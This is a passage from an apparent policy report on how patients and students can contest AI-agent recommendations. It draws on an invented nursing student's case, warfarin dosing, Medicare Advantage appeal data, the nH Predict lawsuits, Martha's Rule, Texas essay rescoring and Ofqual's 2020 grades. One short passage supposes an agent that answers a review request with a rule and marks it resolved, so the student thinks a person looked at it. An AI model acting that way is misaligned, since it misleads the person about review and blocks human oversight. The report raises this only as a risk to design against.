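In the United States, the rules are narrower and vary by state. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's clinical information that a clinic produces with generative AI. Each message must include a disclaimer and clear instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. If a Californian doctor approved the note about 4 mg, the clinic would therefore not have to tell her patient how to reach someone, even though the patient may still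 have a question the doctor hadn't considered.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions follow the same pattern. Businesses must comply with them from January 2027. The regulations cover significant decisions about education and health care and let people opt out, though a business can often instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. But they apply only to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The privacy act behind them also excludes public and non-profit colleges and much medical information.

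Students usually depend on their college's own appeal rules. These tend to cover formal decisions, such as a mark or removal from a programme, on limited grounds: a procedural mistake, bias, or circumstances the student had good reason not to mention earlier. The night shifts might qualify as such a circumstance if the nursing programme expelled him. But an email advising him to change major may not count as a decision under the rules, so he might have nothing to appeal.

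Outside bodies rarely replace a university's academic judgement with their own. In England and Wales, a student who has exhausted the university's procedure can complain for free to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. It can examine how the university behaved, but not whether an essay deserved a pass. American courts are also reluctant to overrule academic judgements. In *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a public university didn't have to hold a formal hearing before dismissing a medical student on academic grounds.

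Patients have an easier informal route, because asking for a second opinion is normal in medicine. Patients of England's National Health Service can ask for one but have no legal right to it, and American patients may have to pay. The second doctor may also know nothing about the AI agents that recommended a dose, and so can disagree with the dose without discovering that it was based on an old blood test. Where it applies, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even after a human has approved the recommendation, but not a right to a new review.

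An institution that wants people to have a real chance to correct a recommendation therefore has to create its own review procedure. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* distinguishes contestability (the ability to challenge a decision and have it genuinely reconsidered) from voice (influence over how the institution uses AI) and exit (a practical way to avoid the AI altogether). A patient might decline an AI tool in the consulting room and still wait in a referral queue that AI manages. A review procedure provides only contestability, so the student can use it to challenge this recommendation, but the agents will go on calculating his risk score.

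### What people want from a review

Evidence about what people want is limited, and little of it concerns students. In a 2023 survey of US adults cited in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, 62.7 per cent said it was "very true" that being notified of AI use in their care was important to them. Two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days, preferred accurate AI to explainable AI in the health scenarios they considered. This preference is compatible with wanting human review, because someone who cares mostly about getting the right answer has good reason to want mistakes corrected. Patients in the earlier focus groups asked for the ability to dispute and correct mistakes.

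In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked how people would want someone to review an algorithmic decision that affected them. Participants chose between review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, how the review worked and how long it took. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result, and they judged human review with participation to be the fairest. Their comments suggest that self-interest also played a part, since they associated a fair process with a better chance of a favourable outcome.

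These were choices between hypothetical processes, and people who have just lost a place on a course may feel differently. But the preference for taking part fits the gap in the law. If a college responds to a request by having another advisor reread the file without talking to the student, it provides a human reviewer but not what the student needs most, a chance to mention the night shifts.

Yu adds that even when patients have the same formal rights, those who stand to gain most from them find them hardest to use, because people differ in their access to technology and their confidence with it. A review procedure available only through a portal login will mostly serve people who are comfortable using portals.

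### From the notice to a pause

Suppose the college didn't send the careful email. On 3 November, Daniel's advisor, Maria Lopez, has 40 drafts waiting and approves the agents' version with one click. That version recommends public health, and the system blocks Daniel from registering for nursing courses until he has "confirmed his plans". Registration closes on 14 November.

The college has to notify the student when it places the block, or he may discover it only when he tries to register on the last day. Besides what any explanation should contain, the notice has to state what he can't do in the meantime and the date after which the college could no longer easily undo the effect. Below that, one line is enough to explain how to request a review: "To have a different advisor look at this, reply to this email, ring the advising office or come in."

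Daniel replies, "can i talk to someone, there was a reason for that term." The college should treat this as a request for review, even though he hasn't used that word or filled in a form. It should also accept a request from a relative or friend he has authorised, which matters even more for patients who are confused or very ill.

Some advising systems already let students reach a person. Tamascelli, Bunch and colleagues (2025), in *Academic Advising Chatbot Powered with AI Agent*, describe ARGObot, a single-agent chatbot that answers questions from the student handbook, searches the web when the handbook isn't enough and can bring in a person by email. It emails an advisor when a student asks for a human, according to the developers of AdvisingWise. The student doesn't have to find out whose job it is to answer, which removes one common reason for giving up.

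An email can still sit unread if the advisor has several hundred students or is on holiday. The request should enter a queue that a named person is responsible for, and Daniel should get an immediate acknowledgement with a date. The agent that receives his message must pass it on without judging whether he has a good case. Otherwise, an agent trained to be helpful might answer him with the rule on failed courses, mark the question as resolved and leave him thinking a person had considered it.

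Martha's Rule, which the National Health Service has introduced in English hospitals, is a precedent from outside AI. It lets patients and families who fear that someone is deteriorating ask for an urgent review by a different team at any hour, without first persuading the team in charge. The woman on warfarin needs something similar on a smaller scale, such as a phone number she can call to reach a clinician before she takes tonight's tablet.

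Once a request arrives, the institution must decide whether to suspend the effect until someone has looked. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, L the harm of leaving a wrong one in force during the review, and D the harm of delaying a right one. Pausing does less expected harm when pL > (1 − p)D, or

p > D / (L + D)

Daniel could lose a term if a wrong block stays in force, but lifting a correct one for a week would do almost no harm, because he can still change major later. If the first harm (L) is 50 times the second (D), the college should pause the block whenever the chance of an error is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

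Recommendations that patients or students ask to have reviewed are usually more likely to be wrong than recommendations overall. Suppose 60 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that 10 per cent of people with a wrong recommendation ask for a review, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else. The institution then gets about 25 requests, of which 6 concern a wrong recommendation. That is 24 per cent, four times the rate among all recommendations. The percentages are invented, but the rate is higher among requests whenever people with a wrong recommendation are more likely to ask for a review. They often are, because they know facts about themselves that the agents don't.

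The college therefore lifts the block automatically when Daniel's message arrives. The practice can't do the same for the woman. Suspending her dose cut would put her back on 5 mg of warfarin despite the antibiotic, and stopping the drug altogether is dangerous too. So a doctor has to decide what she takes tonight, even if the full review happens tomorrow.

### Choosing the reviewer and the order of reading

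Lopez shouldn't review her own approval unless Daniel is happy for her to. Letting her reconsider is often the quickest solution, because she might change her mind once she hears about the night shifts. If he wants someone else, the reviewer should have taken no part in the first sign-off and should not report to Lopez. A small practice with a single doctor could exchange reviews with a neighbouring practice.

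A review isn't independent just because a different person does it. A new reviewer who only rereads the same summary adds little, as does a second doctor who signs for a dangerous drug that way. The reviewer should first talk to Daniel, and she needs the authority to act on what he tells her. In the invented college, a nursing advisor called Ruth Hayes can lift the block and withdraw the recommendation, but only the progression committee can decide who keeps a place.

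Showing Hayes the agents' recommendation before she forms a view would save time, and the agents may have found a rule she would overlook. But she would then be starting from the answer that the patient or student is disputing. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no measurable benefit in committing to an answer first, but its AI was nearly always right. The agents are much less likely to be right in a set of requests like the example above, where one recommendation in four is wrong.

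It makes sense for Hayes to talk to Daniel, read his transcript and the programme rules, and write down a provisional answer in a sentence or two before she opens the decision record and compares. If the agents found a prerequisite that she missed, she can change her answer, and the record will show that she did and why. These steps would be excessive for a minor request, such as a disputed reminder date.

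The institution also has to decide whether the reviewer makes the decision again from scratch or only checks it for errors. Exam boards in England only check for errors when they review GCSE and A-level marking. A reviewer who wasn't the original marker corrects any marking errors, but may not change a reasonable mark just because she would have given a different one.

Refusing to mark work afresh on request protects the students who don't ask, though it can seem ungenerous. Suppose half of all competent markers would pass a borderline essay. A student who accepts the first mark has a 50 per cent chance of passing. If students who fail can have the essay marked afresh, a student who always asks has a 75 per cent chance (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) with the same essay. Grades would then depend partly on persistence and knowledge of the system.

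The argument is much weaker for a dose or a change of major. No other patient loses anything when the woman gets a second decision, and Daniel isn't competing with other students unless places are scarce. An error check could also miss the problem in Daniel's case, which is that the recommendation was made without a relevant fact. The agents read his transcript correctly, applied the right rule and counted his credits accurately, and Lopez followed the college's process, so a reviewer looking for a mistake would find none and uphold the recommendation.

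Van Kolfschooten cites Sarra's related argument that people may find it very hard to work out what went wrong inside an efficient automated system and to justify changing its output. If Hayes has to prove the agents wrong before she can depart from their recommendation, it will stand by default. If she can decide afresh, she only has to give good reasons for her own answer.

The objection is that Hayes's answer may be worse than the agents', just as doctors' edits often made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse. The risk is smaller after a conversation that produced a new fact, and smaller still if Hayes has to compare her answer with the agents' before sending it.

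### The record, the deadline and the cost

Hayes needs the whole decision record, including the comparison with 31 past students and the entry showing that nobody knew why Daniel's grades fell. Daniel should be able to see most of it too. The original email alone lets him argue only about his grades in general, but with the comparison he can also point out that it treats a student who worked nights like one who struggled with the subject. The college would have to remove anything that could identify the other students, and may want to talk Daniel through his risk score before showing it to him.

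Legal rights of access are a poor substitute because they are slow. An organisation normally has a month to answer a request for personal data under the GDPR, and US colleges have up to 45 days to let students inspect their education records under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, but Daniel's registration closes in 11 days. Van Kolfschooten suggests building people's rights into the system, so that it records the grounds for each decision and lets the person request them there. For Daniel, the acknowledgement could include a link to the record.

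The review should finish before the effect becomes hard to reverse, with enough time left to act on the result. The college promises an answer within five working days, by 10 November, which leaves Daniel four days to register. If Hayes misses that date, the block stays off and the head of advising takes over the case. Without a rule for late reviews, a delay has the same effect as a refusal. The woman's review has to finish within hours, so the practice needs someone on call.

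At 45 minutes each, the 25 requests in the example above would take staff about 19 hours per 1,000 recommendations, on top of the 50 hours that sign-off takes at three minutes a draft. The institution could charge the person who asks. Exam boards in England charge for reviews of marking and usually refund the fee if the grade changes. A refundable fee discourages requests with little chance of success, but it also discourages people who can't risk the money. Daniel took the night shifts because he was short of money, and a fee would stop some of the students with the strongest cases from asking.

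Free review is the better default for recommendations that could affect someone's health or place on a course, and the institution can cover it with the time the agents save. If reviews use up all of that time, the system wasn't saving as much as it seemed to. A hospital or college could also require the supplier, by contract, to pay for reviews that trace an error to the software. It would then need an independent person to decide the cause, because the supplier would have an interest in blaming the advisor.

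### An answer, a remedy and a correction

After a 20-minute conversation, Hayes could write:

> Dear Daniel,
>
> I am withdrawing the recommendation that you move to public health. You can register for nursing courses now, and I have kept you a seat in pharmacology.
>
> Our software compared you with past students who had similar grades. It had no record of your night shifts, and Maria Lopez didn't know about them when she approved its suggestion. You told me that you stopped in August, and you have missed no classes since then. I think that term is a poor guide to how you will do now.
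>
> The risk is still there. If you fail pharmacology again, you will lose your place under the programme's rules. The tutoring centre will ring you this week.
>
> I can't change your existing grades. If you think one of them is wrong, the exams office can explain how to challenge it.
>
> Ruth Hayes, nursing advisor

The answer addresses the point he raised and states what it changed. "We have reviewed your case and confirmed our decision" would do neither, and he couldn't tell from it whether anyone had read his message. If Hayes disagrees with him, perhaps because she thinks he failed pharmacology for other reasons, she would still have to explain why the night shifts didn't change her view and how he can take the matter further.

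The remedy should also make up for what Daniel lost while he waited. If the pharmacology class filled up during the block, lifting the block wouldn't get him in, which is why Hayes has kept him a seat. If the college charged him for registering late, it should refund the fee. If she can't grant the remedy, she should send the file and her reasons to the committee so that Daniel doesn't have to start again with a new form.

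The review could still fail at this point because other agents may have the old conclusion stored. The planning agent's profile might list him as leaving nursing. The financial aid agent may have recalculated his grant for public health, and the writing agent may have a reminder ready for next week. If Hayes only changes his registration, he could receive an email in January congratulating him on his new major.

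European law requires part of this clean-up. Under Articles 16 and 19 of the GDPR, people can have inaccurate personal data corrected, and the organisation must normally tell everyone it disclosed the data to. US students can ask their college to amend inaccurate or misleading records. Neither right fits Daniel's problem perfectly, because his grades are accurate but the agents drew the wrong inference from them.

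Finding every copy may be difficult. In October the ICO asked for evidence on how organisations manage AI agents. One of its concerns, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), is that the sources and recipients of personal data can change each time an agent's workflow runs. The ICO suggests keeping a register that gives each agent an owner, a set purpose and set permissions. A college with such a register would at least know whom to ask about which agents had received Daniel's proposed change of major.

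Hayes should first correct the source with a short entry about the low grades. The system owner then deletes the agents' conclusions from the old version and reruns the case. If the agents still propose public health, either an old copy remains somewhere or the planning agent ignores the new entry. A human reviewer then has to block the proposal until someone fixes the system, or it will reappear in Lopez's drafts next term.

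His case may also reveal a fault that affects people who never asked for a review. If three students in a month turn out to have had a bad term for temporary reasons, the college should look for others whom the agents steered away from nursing on the same evidence. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes setting such triggers in advance and naming someone outside the team that runs the system who can invoke them. The team itself will be inclined to treat each request as an exception.

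## What happens when people appeal

None of the multi-agent studies described so far counted appeals. Most used actors, old records or benchmark questions, so no real patient or student could object. The live pilots report how often people approved a draft or how many messages were sent. The nearest evidence comes from other decisions that people contest: refusals of insurance cover, urgent reviews in English hospitals under Martha's Rule, machine-scored essays in Texas, England's calculated grades of 2020 and accusations of cheating with AI. Each differs from a multi-agent recommendation. Insurers save money by refusing care, while a clinic gains nothing from a wrong warfarin dose. Martha's Rule doesn't involve AI. Texas and England each used a single automated scoring system, and AI detectors are used to accuse students rather than advise them.

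### Refusals of care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Private insurers run a version called Medicare Advantage, and nearly all its members need the insurer's approval in advance (prior authorisation) for some expensive kinds of care. A patient or doctor can appeal against a refusal for free. The insurer usually has 30 days to answer, or 72 hours in an urgent case. If it upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

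*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research group KFF, gives the fullest recent count. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, or 7.7 per cent. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the refusals appealed. Of every 1,000 refusals, insurers therefore overturned about 93 at least in part, while 885 went unchallenged.

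KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a newer overturn rate of 67 per cent, for 2025. This figure covers only six large insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't show that appeals have become harder to win. Insurers also don't have to publish the number of appeals, so one that reports overturning 0 per cent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

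The overall rate averages over large differences between types of care. The US health department's inspector general examined requests for care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the results in the first three columns below, and the last column is the product of the second and third.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed on appeal |
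|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The overturn rates range from 36 to 95 per cent, yet appeals reversed a similar share of all refusals in each of the three rows. A regulator who looked only at overturn rates would worry most about nursing facilities, where insurers refused the fewest requests. The American Hospital Association, whose members want insurers to pay for such care, points out that the success of rehabilitation appeals ranged from 14 to 86 per cent, so a patient's chances may depend heavily on the insurer.

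Winning an appeal doesn't undo all of the harm. KFF reports that an initial refusal delayed the care by five to six days on average, and many patients pay part of the cost of each extra day in hospital.

### What an 80 per cent overturn rate can mean

The 2024 figures fit very different error rates, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. The 80 per cent success rate on appeal is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many refusals were wrong. If every appeal was decided correctly, each row below gives the same 115 appeals and 93 successes per 1,000 refusals.

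| Wrong refusals per 1,000 | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 100% | 2% |
| 500 | 19% | 4% |
| 807 | 11.5% | 11.5% |

The overturn rate and the number of appeals aren't enough to tell the insurer in the top row from the one in the bottom row. The first decides well, and everyone it wrongly refuses appeals. The second gets four in five refusals wrong, and people appeal more or less at random.

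Some Medicare figures suggest that people choose strong cases to appeal. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, patients and suppliers appealed against only 1.5 per cent of refusals of medical equipment in 2022 and won 64 per cent of those appeals. For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed against 20 per cent of refusals and won 26 per cent of the appeals. Kaiser is an exception, because its Medicare Advantage members appealed against only 1.6 per cent of refusals in 2024, the lowest share among the large insurers, but also had the lowest success rate, 51 per cent.

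The trend in appeals suggests that many mistakes go uncorrected. People appealed 11.5 per cent of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019, and the overturn rate stayed above 80 per cent throughout. If people had been appealing only their strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the rate should have fallen noticeably. Many people who don't appeal would therefore probably win if they did, although the mix of refusals may also have changed.

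The review itself also affects the rate. A reviewer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has now sent a missing document, in which case the first decision was reasonable given the file at the time. The review worked as it should, as it did when Daniel's account of his night shifts changed Ruth Hayes's answer. An insurer may also reverse a refusal to protect its public quality rating, which suffers if it upholds the refusal and the independent reviewer disagrees. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that automatic outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine their own refusals more carefully. Insurers without automatic outside review overturned a smaller share in 2025, with 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the federal insurance marketplace. Those plans serve different people, however, so outside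 review may explain only part of the gap.

To tell these explanations apart, an institution needs to know why each appeal succeeded and how reviewers would have decided the cases nobody appealed. If most reversals rely on a new document, the fault lies mainly in how the institution gathers facts. If reviewers reverse refusals on an unchanged file, either the first decisions were poor or the reviewers are too generous, and outside clinicians could reread some of those files to find out which. Outside clinicians should also read a random sample of unappealed refusals. If they found that 60 out of 200 were wrong, the error rate among unappealed refusals would be about 30 per cent, give or take six points.

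An experiment would show more about the people who don't appeal. Suppose an insurer offers a random half of the people it refuses help with an appeal. Without help, 10 per cent appeal and 80 per cent of them win. With help, 30 per cent appeal and 60 per cent of them win. For every 1,000 refusals, help leads to 200 more appeals and 100 more wins, so half of the people it persuaded to appeal had a winning case. A college could run a similar experiment by having someone phone a random half of the students whose advisors have approved a change of major.

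Medicare's regulator doesn't yet collect data this detailed. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the HHS inspector general's report on nursing facilities, recommends collecting a record of each request, including the type of service and any contractor involved. The regulator has begun a pilot and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

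### The lawsuits over algorithms

The same report found that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled half of all requests for admission to a nursing facility. Insurers overturned 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* puts the figure for UnitedHealth itself at 99.7 per cent. An insurer that overturns so many refusals on appeal has either wrongly refused almost everyone who appealed or stopped defending its refusals.

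NaviHealth also makes nH Predict, the algorithm at issue in lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana. It predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, recounts the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

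News reports often repeat the lawsuit's claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. The newsletter explains that this is the share of appealed refusals that insurers reversed, while the complaint alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, 1,000 refusals would lead to two appeals, whose outcomes would be little evidence about the other 998. The inspector general's 97 per cent is similarly limited because the report doesn't identify which refusals involved an algorithm. The report also counts refused admissions, while Lokken's family objected to the end of care he was already receiving. This difference may partly explain why the appeal rates are so far apart.

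Humana and UnitedHealth both deny the central allegation that the nH Predict tool decides coverage. In the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document in the Humana case, the company maintains that physicians made every refusal individually. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients may find it hard to prove an algorithm handled their claim.

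The UnitedHealth case has become a dispute about what sign-off means. The judge let the breach-of-contract claim proceed because the insurer's documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data or medical guidelines behind the tool.

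UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the medical directors and coordinators who made recommendations. According to the newsletter, naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep the length of stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's projection, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If the evidence confirms this, physicians may have had little freedom to decide otherwise, even if one signed every refusal.

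The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone in the same position. Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In the Humana case, the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) set 15 October 2026 as the date for the same request.

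A third case, outside Medicare Advantage, concerns Cigna's PxDx system. The plaintiffs allege that it let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked to represent three million people. A class action of this size could compensate people who never appealed, which individual appeals can't do. In the UnitedHealth case, *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes one measure of damages as the amount members overpaid for their insurance.

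None of the three cases has reached trial, and litigation is a slow way to find out who made a decision. Cigna alone has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). With a record of what the algorithm proposed, what the physician opened and what she changed, a reviewer could answer much of that question for each patient within minutes.

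### Martha's Rule in English hospitals

Patients, families and hospital staff can call the Martha's Rule helplines for free. The helplines offer a human review rather than an appeal, so callers don't have to show that anyone made a mistake. NHS England introduced the scheme after Martha Mills, aged 13, died of sepsis in 2021. Her parents had repeatedly raised concerns, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

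Luck reports in *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule* that the helplines received 12,301 calls between September 2024 and February 2026. About a third (4,047) concerned a deteriorating patient. These led to 1,786 changes of treatment and 534 potentially life-saving interventions, such as a transfer to a specialist ward.

The two later figures, 1,786 and 534, probably don't overlap. NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* counted 1,885 changes of treatment by December 2025, including 446 life-saving interventions. The later figure of 1,786 is smaller, so it seems to exclude life-saving interventions. Adding 1,786 and 534 gives 2,320, or 19 per cent of all calls, which matches the share in December.

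The success rate depends a lot on what counts as success. Almost 3,000 other calls dealt with clinical problems such as delayed medicines or tests, and 3,054 helped with communication or plans for leaving hospital. If these count, about two calls in three changed something. Neither rate is comparable with the Medicare figures, because an insurer's refusal is a decision that a reviewer can reverse, whereas many callers under Martha's Rule were worried about something staff had not yet decided. A call can also be worthwhile when the patient turns out to be stable, because the family couldn't have known that without asking.

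Martha's Rule has produced fewer calls than hospitals often fear from an easy route to review. LBC's *Martha’s Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England* reports a record 1,678 calls in July 2026, and the scheme had reached 221 hospital sites by then or soon after. That is about eight calls per site in the busiest month. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts received only 69 calls and needed no extra clinical staff, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es*. So few calls could also mean that people in waiting rooms didn't know about the phone number.

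These figures give the practice treating the woman on warfarin some reason to think it could manage a phone line for urgent concerns about a dose.

### Rescored essays in Texas

In late 2023, Texas began using a computer to score most written answers on its state school tests, known as STAAR. People score about a quarter of the answers. A school district can ask for a person to rescore a test, and parents make requests through the district. Rescoring costs $50 per test, but the state waives the fee if the score rises.

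In 2024 the Dallas school district asked for about 4,600 reading tests to be rescored, and roughly 2,000 of the scores (43 per cent) went up. If the district paid for every request that didn't raise a score, it spent about $130,000 on them. A district with less money, or without staff to look for doubtful scores, could not have done this on the same scale.

The 43 per cent figure for Dallas may overstate how often the computer was wrong, because the district had reason to choose tests whose scores looked likely to rise, and two competent people can give the same essay different scores. The state could find out by having people rescore a random sample of computer-scored essays without seeing the computer's scores, and having other people rescore a sample that people had scored first. If both kinds of score changed equally often, the changes would mostly reflect ordinary disagreement between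 markers.

### England's calculated grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers sent in a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then adjusted the grades with a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's past results. A-level students received their results on 13 August, and the model had lowered 39 per cent of their teachers' grades.

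Students couldn't appeal directly, so their school had to appeal for them, normally by showing that someone had used the wrong data or failed to follow the procedure. The government promised free appeals and offered a further route based on mock exam results, but Ofqual suspended the rules for that route within hours of publishing them. Universities wanted final grades by early September.

These grounds did not address many students' objections. A brilliant student at a school with a poor record could lose a grade even when the data were correct and everyone had followed the procedure. A review that only checked for errors would not have helped Daniel either.

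On 17 August, after protests, Ofqual and the government withdrew the calculated grades. Students received their teachers' grade, or the model's if it was higher. The normal appeal route therefore had almost no time to work, and there is almost no useful data on how often appeals overturned a grade. The withdrawal corrected the grades of all students the model had marked down, including those who would never have appealed.

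Some of the lowered grades may have been right, despite the withdrawal. With the teachers' grades restored, about 38 per cent of A-level entries received an A or A*, up from about a quarter the year before. Teachers had clearly been generous on average, but nobody could identify which individual grades were too high. The government chose to accept some undeserved high grades rather than leave undeserved low ones in place.

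### Accusations of using AI

An AI detector estimates how likely it is that a program wrote a piece of text. Its output serves as an accusation, so the student has to defend work he has already done. He can usually appeal within his university first, and then go to an outside body or a court.

National figures on these appeals are scarce. Australia's ABC reported in 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about nine in ten of them related to AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of the cases after investigating, and later stopped using its detector. These dismissals came before any appeal, but many students still had to answer accusations that the university then dropped.

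The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, a free service for students in England and Wales, has upheld some complaints about accusations of AI use and rejected others. It publishes case summaries to help universities learn from them, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Courts have also ruled both ways, depending largely on the evidence. In 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts declined to order Hingham High School to raise the grade of a student it had punished for using AI in a history project. Besides a detector's result, the school had the document's revision history, which suggested that he had spent far less time on the project than his classmates had. A New York state court later ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a student whose essay a detector had flagged, finding that the university had no valid basis for its decision. The student's family reportedly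 spent more than $100,000 on the case.

These rulings concern evidence of misconduct, so a college can't use them to judge its advice about majors. They do show how much a student needs a record that someone can check, such as a revision history. He can explain a gap in that history, but a detector's score gives him almost nothing to respond to.

### Who appeals

The Medicare figures can't show whether poorer or less educated patients appeal less, because insurers report only totals for each contract. Martha's Rule provides better evidence about who knows they can ask for a review. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* reports that 32 per cent of 2,047 people surveyed in September 2025 had heard of the scheme. People with higher education were four times as likely to know about it, and awareness was 40 per cent higher in upper income groups. An evaluation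 at three hospitals also found barriers for people who are isolated, have poor literacy or cognitive impairments, or struggle with English.

In actual use, however, 26.1 per cent of the calls that identified a deteriorating patient were about patients from the most deprived groups, and 14.5 per cent were about those from the least deprived. This may mean that posters on the ward reach people whom news coverage does not. But poorer people also tend to be ill and in hospital more often, so they could account for more of the calls and still be less likely to call when they need to. Settling this would require knowing how many patients in each group deteriorated, including those nobody called about.

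Professional help seems to make a large difference. Hospital staff made 1,781 of the Martha's Rule calls, and 61 per cent of those calls identified someone who was deteriorating. If the overall total includes staff calls, the figure for everyone else is about 28 per cent. Staff know which signs are dangerous, so a patient with a nurse willing to ring on their behalf has an advantage. In Medicare Advantage, a doctor can appeal for a patient, but a patient whose doctor has no time for the paperwork has to manage alone. KFF cites earlier research in which a quarter of insured adults had difficulty understanding the terms their insurer used.

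The patients least able to appeal may also face the most refusals. The HHS OIG report found that insurers refused 40 per cent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent of requests from everyone else. Some of those refusals may be justified, since residents already receive some care. But many residents are frail or have dementia, and would depend on a relative or the home to appeal for them.

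Similar differences arise in schools before anyone appeals. Ofqual's model largely kept teachers' grades in very small classes, where it had too few past results. Private schools have more of these classes, and their share of top A-level grades initially rose by more than twice as much as that of state comprehensives. Students at large state schools therefore had more lowered grades to contest, and they depended on busy schools to appeal for them.

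Students who are not native English speakers may be the most likely to be falsely accused of using AI, and may also find it hardest to write a persuasive defence. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays by non-native English speakers through seven AI detectors, which on average wrongly labelled 61 per cent as machine-written. Detectors have changed since then, but the finding is still a reason for caution about any appeal that requires a written statement in English.

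An institution can rely less on people knowing how to appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the patient or doctor must make the first appeal, but if the plan upholds its refusal, the case goes to an outside reviewer without a second request. A college could go further and have a second advisor talk to every student who would lose a place on a course because of a proposed change of major. If there were 30 such students a year, a 20-minute conversation with each would take ten hours, and Daniel would have a chance to mention his night shifts even if he didn't know he could appeal.

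## Measuring whether approval and appeal work

A college that has a second advisor talk to every student at risk of losing their place needs to find out whether those conversations change anything. According to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, independent evaluations of human oversight have mostly used simulated conditions. The college therefore has to collect its own figures, each of which can be misleading.

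### What to count

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes four ways a review of bank paperwork can end: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, changes something that was right, or passes an unclear case to someone else. An institution that records only "approved" and "changed" can't tell whether a reviewer's change was a correction or a mistake.

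| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong recommendations that reviewers correct or reject, divided by all the wrong ones they review | How serious the missed errors were |
| Harmful edits | Sound recommendations that reviewers make wrong, divided by all the sound ones they review | Gradual loss of useful detail |
| Time per case | Median time from opening a draft to signing it | Whether the reviewer spent the time checking facts or trimming sentences |
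| Override rate by reviewer | Drafts each reviewer changes or rejects, divided by drafts reviewed | Whether the changes were right |
| Requests for human review | Requests per 1,000 recommendations | People who don't know they can ask, or are afraid to |
| Overturn rate | Appeals that change the decision, divided by appeals decided | Wrong decisions that nobody appeals |
| Time to remedy | Days from when a wrong decision takes effect until someone has undone its effects | People who gave up, since their cases never reach a remedy |
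| Group differences | Each measure above, by age, race, income and first language | Bias that affects people before they enter the count |

Time to remedy should be measured until the harm ends. For Daniel, that is the day he has a seat in pharmacology, which may be later than the day Ruth Hayes writes to him. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also recommends testing whether people can find and use the appeal process, and counting how often the same problem comes back. If the agents propose public health to Daniel again next term, that should count as a recurrence, even though his review succeeded.

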